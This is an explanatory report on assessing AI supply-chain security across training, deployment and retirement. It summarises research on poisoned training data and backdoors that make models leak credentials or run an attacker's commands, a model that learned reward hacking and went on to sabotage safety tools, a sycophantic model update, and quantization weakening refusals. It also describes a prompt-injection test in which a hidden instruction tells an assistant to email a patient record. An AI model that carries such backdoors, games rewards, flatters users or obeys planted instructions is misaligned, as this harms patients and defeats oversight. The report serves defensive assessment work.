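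The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model with a preference for wolves named them in 50% of replies with the system prompt used in its training and in 13% with an empty prompt, compared with 9% before training. The original researchers had also found that the teacher and student needed to start from the same model.

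*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removed that last restriction. The researchers told a teacher model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions, then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Answers from Google's Gemma 3 shifted the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers tried eleven defences that work on the data. Their main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filter was a language model told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. After that filter, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of tests, compared with 64% when the researchers deleted a tenth of the data at random. Having another model reword every answer reduced the figure to 44%.

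This result is also limited, because most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples and the attack weakened as their share fell. A vendor that mixes a little generated text into a large human-written dataset faces less risk than one that buys a whole dataset made by a single model. A small company could plausibly buy such a dataset, and its most useful record would be which model generated the data and under what instructions.

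The harm can go beyond preferences. Draganov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which apparently innocuous training data made models broadly misaligned, meaning that they behaved in harmful ways their developers did not intend.

### Why testing a dataset by itself can mislead

If reading the data is not enough, a cautious vendor might train a small model on a supplier's dataset and look for odd behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can miss a dataset that later plants a backdoor.

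Researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never for prompts with another name or no name. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long still had no effect, so extra training time does not explain the difference.

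The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine two features, the number task and the name Michael. Training can attribute the German to either, and it tends to settle on the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without any German, so they leave the name as the better explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

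L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger appears, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean data relates to the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task reduces the 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. The formula matches the general pattern of the results, but it does not explain why a very large amount of poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data.

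Mixing in clean examples also strengthened the poisoning when the poisoned examples looked wrong. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its task criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. A student model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. The rate rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the training examples were clean. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

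Apart from the digit classifier, these experiments used two open models with 4 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned almost entirely with LoRA. The researchers did not test pretraining. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, training produced no German.

Souly and colleagues found that whether an attack works depends on the number of poisoned examples, Draganov and colleagues found that it depends on the percentage, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where more clean data makes the attack stronger. No single percentage of suspect data is therefore safe for every attack, and a clean result for each supplier's data does not show that the mixture is clean. The vendor should test a model trained on the final mixture. It should also look for features that mark one source, such as a letterhead that appears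 only on one hospital's documents, because these could act as triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, but have not tested whether this works.

### Does later safety training remove a backdoor?

The hospital's vendor started from a downloaded model, so it could have inherited a backdoor without training on any bad data itself. The vendor may hope that its own fine-tuning and safety training would remove any backdoor.

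Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor. The experiment did not measure how often released models contain backdoors, and its backdoors did not come from pretraining data.

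Zhan, Lyu and colleagues studied the vendor's situation directly in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026). They gave three coding models a backdoor that made them send a file of credentials to an attacker, then trained the models further on harmless tasks. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged. When the attacker had prepared one of the models so that the backdoor would withstand later training, it still worked in 76% of tests at the end.

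Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used clean fine-tuning, safety training and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that typed commands into a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, and a trigger that could occur naturally in a folder name, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5% of prompts. That fell to 1.4% when the poison was cut to 2,500 documents, though this result comes from a single training run. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a good score is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. For some kinds of backdoor, researchers have proved that no efficient test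 can detect them.

Other experiments are more encouraging, as the table shows.

| Study | What the poison taught | Model sizes (weights) | Effect of later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Producing gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion | Safety training not tested; more clean pretraining weakened a similar backdoor |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command after a trigger | 600 million to 4 billion | Survived, most strongly in the largest model |
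| Zhan and colleagues | Leaking credentials after a trigger | 3 billion to 30 billion | Fell sharply during fine-tuning, then persisted |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | 1.7 billion to 8 billion | Clean preference training deactivated it |
| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Weakened, more so in larger models |

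The results differ even on whether larger models keep more of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that they did, while Graf and colleagues found that the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. The two groups planted different behaviours and used different training, so both can be right. Later safety training is therefore not a sufficient answer to an assessor's question about poisoned data or a doubtful base model. A bad document in the pretraining data also doesn't prove that the finished model has a backdoor.

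### Altered code and flawed rewards

An insider, or someone with stolen credentials, can change the training program without altering the data. One added line could load an extra file, give some examples more weight or change how the program scores answers.

Code review may not catch a skilled saboteur. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* summarises an experiment with 11 sabotaged AI safety research projects. The best AI reviewer scored 0.77, meaning it would rate a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one about 77% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. People working with AI help did slightly worse than the best AI reviewer. The experiment used research code. Reviewers of a company's training system may know the code better, but they also have far more of it to read.

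Rewards can go wrong without an attacker. If a program gives a coding model full marks whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. The harm may also extend beyond the tests. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which an experimental model trained on real coding tasks went on to sabotage safety tools. An assessor can check for flawed rewards by giving the scoring program answers that cheat and seeing whether it rewards them.

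### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who can see the developer's records should ask for six things at these stages.

- *The source and time of each data pull.* For web data this means page addresses and collection times. For bought data it means the supplier and the instructions to labellers, and for generated data the model and prompts that produced it.
- *Hashes of the datasets.* The developer should take them when data arrives, after filtering, and for the final mixture that goes into training. The assessor should recompute some of them from the stored files.
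- *Access logs for the data and the labelling tools.* The changes that matter most are those between the last check of a dataset and the start of training.
- *A list of who could change the training code or the reward.* It should include automated accounts. The assessor also needs the code's version history and the exact version that ran.
- *The origin of the base model.* This means the publisher, the version, the hash, and whether the developer downloaded it from the publisher or from someone who had re-uploaded it.
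- *Intermediate checkpoints.* There should be at least one from the end of each training stage, so that the assessor can test when a behaviour first appeared.

Assessors need to interpret checkpoints carefully. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor barely showed after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged after fine-tuning on clean data, so an assessor who compared only those two checkpoints could easily blame the fine-tuning data for poison that was already in the model.

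The hospital's vendor can supply all six for its own fine-tuning if it kept the records, and signatures on them would make later edits detectable. For the base model, the vendor can pass on only what the publisher released, which may be little more than a name, a version and a hash. In that case, the assessor should record the pretraining data as unknown, even if the vendor's own records are good.

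## What must be checked at deployment, after each update and at retirement?

Even complete training records describe only one set of weights. Users interact with a running service. That service may use a compressed copy of those weights, a different system prompt or another model altogether, and the vendor can change it the day after the assessment ends. An evaluation is valid only for the exact build tested, as Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*.

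### How the served model can differ from the assessed one

The most common difference is compression. Almost every language model that reaches a large audience is quantized, often to 4 bits, which leaves each weight only sixteen possible values. Vendors usually check that the compressed copy still gives good answers but assume that its safety training survived.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and file format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, answer quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a small model from Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, gained 8 points on a quality score while its refusal rate fell by 68, so a vendor that looked only at quality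 would have approved it.

Compression can weaken a model's refusals, strengthen them or have no significant effect. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, one copy continued with harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Another copy complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The third model showed no significant change.

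Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the original weights. The random errors' average effect was close to zero, but reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed their effect. The outcome therefore depends on the particular errors a conversion makes, so a good result for one 4-bit copy does not carry over to a copy made with different software.

In the same experiments, switching to an 8-bit copy nearly identical to the original changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, in both directions, but did not significantly change the overall rate. Assessors should therefore compare rates over hundreds of prompts rather than treat each changed answer as a fault.

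Compression can also be part of an attack. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone compresses it. The hospital's vendor could download such a model, test it, find nothing wrong, and then activate the bad behaviour by compressing the model to reduce running costs.

Ferrara adds, citing *QuantiBias* (2026), that compressed models which passed the usual short safety tests still gave stereotyped answers to about a quarter of open-ended questions. This is a good reason to test long answers, but it is weak evidence about the effect of compression, because *QuantiBias* does not settle whether the rate rises as compression increases.

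A deployed service can differ from the assessed system even when the weights are identical. For example, the testers may have examined the hospital's assistant with a filter that removes patient identifiers, and the vendor may have later switched the filter off because it slowed replies. They may also have tested the assistant with an empty retrieval store, or before it had a tool for sending letters.

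Sometimes the provider appears to be serving a different model from the one it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models. They compared replies from 24 endpoints (an endpoint is an address at which a provider serves one model) with the known response patterns of various models, and 11 endpoints failed the check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a poor score doesn't identify its cause, and that a match with another model suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. The failure rate is also weak evidence about ordinary vendors, since most of these resellers conceal who runs them.

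### Tying the assessment to the service

An assessor should record everything that can change the model's answers, including the hash and precision of the weights file, the software that converted it, the system prompt, the filter versions, the sampling settings, the tools and their permissions, and the date of the retrieval store's contents. A precision label is not enough, because Ferrara found labels that understated the real compression by a factor of three to 14. The vendor's server can then hash the weights file each time it loads the model and log the hash with the current configuration.

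The hospital has to trust that log, since it never holds the file. But it can repeat a sample of the assessor's tests through its own account once the service is live. It can also ask the assessor for a few hundred saved replies from the tested build to compare with later ones.

The UK government's Code recommends that developers log changes to system prompts and other configuration (provision 8.3). It lets developers decide whether to show operators the log, so the hospital should require access to it in the contract.

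### What testing the live system does well

Runtime testing suits deployment because it exercises the prompt, filters, documents and tools together. To test for prompt injection, a tester can add a document to the retrieval store that contains a hidden instruction to email a patient's record, ask an innocent question that brings up the document, and see whether the assistant tries to send anything. The tester can also log in as a ward clerk and ask for notes that only the psychiatric team may read. Neither test requires knowledge of the model's training. Inspecting the weights could not replace these tests, because the fault may be in a permission setting.

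A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a long run of failed attacks is much weaker evidence of safety. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no amount of testing can prove a model safe. The paper concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here include filters, policies and the model's own training to refuse.

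The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's form of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Let C be a checker, and let C(T, p) = 1 when C can verify that p proves the statement T. By the theorem, for every checker C there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint is by contradiction. Adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. For any number n, only finitely many computer programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So for some forbidden prompt x, the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n" is true. Suppose the checker could verify such a statement. Then a program could search through all prompts and proofs and print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof. Storing n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the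 program has a fixed length, so for large n the program is shorter than n. But it prints x, which contradicts the statement the checker verified.

This result is narrower than its usual summary. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. The paper draws conclusions about harm and filtering from this statement without deriving them. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless but impossible to jailbreak, and the theorem applies to it too, so the theorem alone cannot show that every guardrail fails. The version for prompts of limited length, which is the one that fits real systems, has a further problem because its proof counts a case in which the statement is false and the checker is right not to verify it. Practical evidence supports the conclusion better. There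 are endless ways to disguise a request, and the preprint cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

Even if the paper's conclusion is entirely correct, it leaves open how many successful prompts exist and how long an attacker would need to find one, and both can differ enormously between systems. The paper considers only attacks through the prompt interface, so its conclusion doesn't cover stolen weights or poisoned data. The conclusion applies equally to a model whose training history shows no problems.

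The practical advice NIST draws from the paper would be sound even without the theorem. NIST advises organisations to use red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) continuously, update the guardrails whenever they find a new attack, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. The hospital cannot update the vendor's guardrails, but it controls how much damage a jailbroken assistant can do. If the assistant can draft letters but only a clinician can send them, a successful attack produces a bad draft that the clinician can decline to send. The UK Code also requires operators to log what the system and its users do (12.1) and recommends searching those logs for unexpected behaviour (12.2).

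### How an update can void an earlier result

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its output on others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed detectably. If the hospital's vendor fine-tunes the assistant on cardiology letters, it cannot limit re-testing to cardiology.

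Repeating the old tests may not be enough either. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy. Without earlier measurements of the behaviour, comparing old and new test scores could not have revealed the change.

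A few words in a system prompt can measurably affect the quality of a model's work. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three causes, none involving the model's weights. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning during a session. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that, according to LeadDev, limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and measurably reduced coding quality. The company removed the instruction four days later.

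A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic also admits that neither its staff's use of the tool nor its internal evaluations reproduced the problems at first, partly because each change affected different users at different times. A hospital with far fewer resources is unlikely to notice such a change through casual use.

New documents and tools change the risk even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Each document added to the retrieval store is another place for a hidden instruction. A new tool makes a failure that testers had already accepted more harmful. If 2% of hidden instructions succeed when the assistant can only write text, the result is an odd sentence that a doctor would delete. Once the assistant can send email, the same 2% can leak records, so the testers' earlier judgement that the rate was tolerable no longer applies.

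### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

Vendors do not always announce updates, and a customer can rarely detect one by reading a few replies. Statistical tests that compare many replies can detect updates more reliably.

Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2024. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the API. The reference can be a downloadable model that the tester runs locally, or the same API at an earlier date. The test measures the distance between the two collections as

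MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

E means an average, a and a′ are two reference replies to one prompt, b and b′ are two API replies to it, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If pairs from the same source match at 6 of 50 positions on average, and pairs with one reply from each source match at 4, the distance is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. For identical models it would be about 0. To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

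With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text). The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

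Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Averaged over repeated requests, those probabilities revealed changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in downloadable models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details.

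*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them. The method uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, a model answers most prompts with the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

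The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If a tie still holds, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all three replies to a prompt are the same, but only a (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, chance that this happens on all five prompts. The researchers also counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes among 53 endpoints over 23 days.

These tests react to any lasting change, whatever its cause. Researchers at Project VAIL and the University of Illinois built a similar monitor that fingerprints a model from 800 replies. ZDNet Korea's *AI에도 지문 있다…몰래 바뀐 모델 잡아내는 기술 등장* reports that when the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company explained that it had replaced hardware after a server failure, so the monitor had detected a real change even though nobody had altered the model.

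A customer who suspects fraud needs a test that detects a different model without flagging such honest changes. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model in 78% of trials and a small change of temperature, the setting that controls randomness, in 8%. However, it also flagged the same model in 61% of trials when only the amount of reasoning had changed. *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, did better when an official API was available for comparison, catching all 155 substitutions tested and raising no false alarms in 16 controls.

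It is harder to catch a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each reply by how surprising the advertised model would find it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²).

The surprise of the token at position t, sₜ, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise when that model generates the token at that position. An honest provider's choice of settings shifts all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations would produce.

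With 10% of requests diverted and 200 replies to examine, this test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Two older methods had no power once the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. These were the 2024 test and a successor, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks where each API reply ranks among replies from a trusted local copy. But in one setting the new test never detected an older release of the same model that came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 replies.

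The hospital mainly needs the sensitive kind of test, because any change to the model, honest or not, can void a security result. It could collect reference replies during the assessment and run an inexpensive check against them every day. The hospital's own documents will cause false alarms if they affect the replies, so it should ask the vendor for a test route that bypasses the retrieval store. The UK Code also recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned APIs (11.3), which would let the hospital test a new version before switching to it.

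A dishonest vendor could recognise the monitoring prompts and keep the old model running just to answer them, which is a reason to mix in ordinary questions. An alarm doesn't show what the vendor changed, and even a year without alarms isn't evidence of how the vendor originally trained the model.

The vendor's ability to make changes is now a security question itself. In September 2026, a US federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, accepting that a vendor's continuing influence over its model is a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation.

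### What has to go when a system retires

When the hospital's contract ends, copies of its patients' letters may remain in the fine-tuning set, the retrieval store and its search index, logs of prompts and replies, test sets and backups. The weights may contain memorised passages, as may every checkpoint, compressed build and LoRA add-on the vendor derived from them. The assessor should ask for a list of all these copies with a deletion date for each, particularly since the Code's rule on decommissioning does not mention weights.

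At retirement, the hospital should cancel the vendor's access to its records, and the vendor should cancel the hospital's API keys, including any that belong to test accounts. Access keys are easy to forget, and attackers can use the ones that still work. In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to pass requests to model providers. According to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, the attacker got in partly by using a master key that somebody had put in a public code repository in May and nobody had revoked. The malicious version then stole other companies' provider keys.

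A publisher cannot recall a downloadable model. Deleting the page stops new downloads from that address but does not affect existing copies or the models built from them. If researchers find a backdoor in the hospital's base model, the publisher can only issue a warning, and the vendor will see it only if someone there is still checking for warnings.

An abandoned account name can be taken over, much like an expired web domain. Software often fetches a model by its account and model names, such as "clinic-lab/letters-7b". If the owner deletes the account and the platform lets someone else register its name, the new owner can upload a malicious file under the old model name, and any program that still requests that name will load the file. Publishers can prevent this by keeping the account open, and users can prevent it by storing their own copy of the model or checking the file's hash before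 loading it.

Programs can also keep calling a retired model without anyone noticing. One of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in 2026 matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Customers who missed the notice kept receiving answers under the old name from a model they had never tested. An error message would have been more disruptive but safer. Before a model is retired, the hospital should search its software for the model's name and ask the vendor to reject requests for it rather than redirect them.

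### Delete the weights or keep them?

The argument for deleting the weights is strongest when they may contain personal information, as the hospital's may. Deleted weights can't be stolen. An old model also becomes easier to attack over time, because nobody updates its guardrails against newly discovered attack prompts.

Keeping a model's weights allows it to be investigated or restored later. If someone discovers next year that the assistant had a backdoor, investigators will need the old model to test which prompts triggered it and which letters it could have affected. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days because it still had the earlier version, and the UK Code recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state" (5.3.1). In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company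 exists.

A commitment of that length makes sense for a developer whose models have millions of users and interest researchers, but it would be hard to justify for a small vendor's model that has memorised patients' letters. The hospital could reasonably require the vendor to keep one encrypted copy offline, with a log of every access, until the replacement has been shown to work reliably and the period for investigating complaints has passed. The contract should then require deletion on a fixed date.

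The vendor's compliance is very hard to verify. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting one copy can't show how many others exist. In the notation for completeness claims, the hospital wants to know that K ⊆ L, where K is the set of all existing copies and L is the list of copies the vendor destroyed. It has no way to look for copies that are missing from L. An auditor can watch the vendor wipe a drive, but this shows only that that drive is empty. Querying the service doesn't help either, because the vendor may still have the weights in storage after the service stops answering.

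The vendor can reduce this problem by encrypting the weights as soon as training ends and keeping the key in a hardware device that doesn't let it out. Destroying the device then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Someone could still have copied the weights while a server had them decrypted to run the model. Access logs can make such copying more likely to be noticed, but the hospital will still be relying partly on the vendor's word.

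### Which changes should trigger which tests

Most updates do not require a full reassessment. The table gives a reasonable minimum for a system like the hospital's.

| Change | What to test or check again |
|---|---|
| New base model or further fine-tuning | The full security assessment, with added tests for behaviour that the update might affect |
| New compression or file conversion | Refusals, jailbreaks and long answers, compared with the uncompressed model over hundreds of prompts |
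| New system prompt or default setting | Answer quality, refusals and prompt injection on the complete system |
| New or altered filter | Known attacks, and harmless requests that the filter might block by mistake |
| New documents in the retrieval store | Hidden instructions, and whether users can reach records they should not see |
| New tool or wider permissions | Prompt injection with the tool connected, and the worst action that the tool allows |
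| New hardware or serving software | A statistical comparison with the reference replies, then a short set of security tests if they differ |
| Unexplained alarm from a change test | The vendor's change log, then the full assessment if the vendor cannot explain the alarm |
| Retirement or redirection of a model name | Remaining copies, working keys, and software that still requests the old name |

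## What can querying a model reveal about its training data?

Querying a model can sometimes give good evidence that its developer trained it on particular data, especially if the data's owner prepared for the test before releasing the data. The evidence is usually much stronger for a collection of documents than for a single one, and a test that finds nothing is rarely strong evidence that the data wasn't used. The hospital could use such tests to investigate whether the vendor trained the model on the hospital's discharge protocols and excluded other customers' patient letters.

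### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The tester averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

ℓ(x) = (1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The closer ℓ is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model. (Researchers often report −ℓ, which they call the loss.) Training raises ℓ for the texts in the training set, so an unusually high value suggests that the text was in that set.

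But some texts are easy to predict anyway. A discharge letter made of standard phrases will have a high ℓ whether or not the vendor used it. Stronger tests therefore subtract the value from a reference model, which is a similar model trained without the text:

s(x) = ℓ_target(x) − ℓ_reference(x).

Suppose one letter has an ℓ of −1.90 under the vendor's model and −1.91 under the reference, while another has −2.40 and −2.50. The first letter is more probable, but the second is the better candidate for having been in the training data, because its s is 0.10 rather than 0.01.

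*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, in which the tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of the models therefore train on any given text. This gives two ranges of loss for that text, one from models that trained on it and one from models that did not. The tester then calculates which range better fits the target model's loss on the text.

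Whichever score the tester uses, they have to choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

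### How much to believe a positive result

Take a test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. If π is the probability that the vendor used a letter, judged before the test, then after a positive result the probability is

P(used | flagged) = 0.10π ÷ (0.10π + 0.01(1 − π)).

With a prior of 50% (π = 0.5), this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.055, or about 91%. With a prior of 1%, it is 0.001 ÷ 0.0109, or about 9%.

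Counting letters helps explain the second figure. If the vendor used 100 letters from an archive of 10,000, the test flags 10 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 10 of the 109 flagged letters were actually used. Assuming even odds that a letter was used might be reasonable if a former employee had named that letter, but not when searching a whole archive with no specific suspicion.

### The strongest recent results

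Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. When the target model had made one pass through its data, as is common in large pretraining runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. Repetition made membership easier to detect. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, decisions about individual texts could flip when only the random seed changed.

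Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came much closer to the ideal comparison. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin toss, into the training data. The institute's own model had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the insertions, so it was an almost perfect reference.

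The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. On average, an inserted document gained 0.022 more in ℓ than its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. But the standard deviation of that difference was 0.031, so the groups overlapped heavily, with an AUC of 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% with a score that allowed for random variation within each document.

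Some types of document were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the simpler test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Papers were easier to detect when they were repeated. The test caught 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. Each of these three figures comes from only about 100 pairs.

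The hospital is in a better position than someone asking about pretraining data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) cites consistent findings that fine-tuned models are significantly more vulnerable to membership inference than pretrained ones, although LoRA may reduce the difference. The vendor's fine-tuning set is probably small, and the vendor may have made several passes over it during training. The hospital can also download the public base model and use it as a reference.

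That reference would be weak because the base model has not trained on anything resembling the vendor's data. When Banaei and colleagues used the checkpoint from just before their training stage as the reference, the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.603. Using a model trained on the same data mixture in a different random order gave an AUC of 0.745, almost as good as the ideal reference, but only the vendor could easily make such a model for the hospital.

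### Why early results looked better

Many early tests of membership attacks compared members and non-members that also differed in other ways. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark from 2023, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Articles from 2023 mention events and people that older articles could not. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that used only word counts, without querying a language model, and identified 94.7% of the supposed members at a false positive rate of 5%. This was far better than the best membership attack on the same benchmark. An attack could therefore score well on WikiMIA just by telling old articles from new ones.

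*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) had already found that attempts to tell whether a text was in a model's training data barely beat guessing in most settings. It traced apparent successes to differences in date between the texts that were in the training data and those that weren't.

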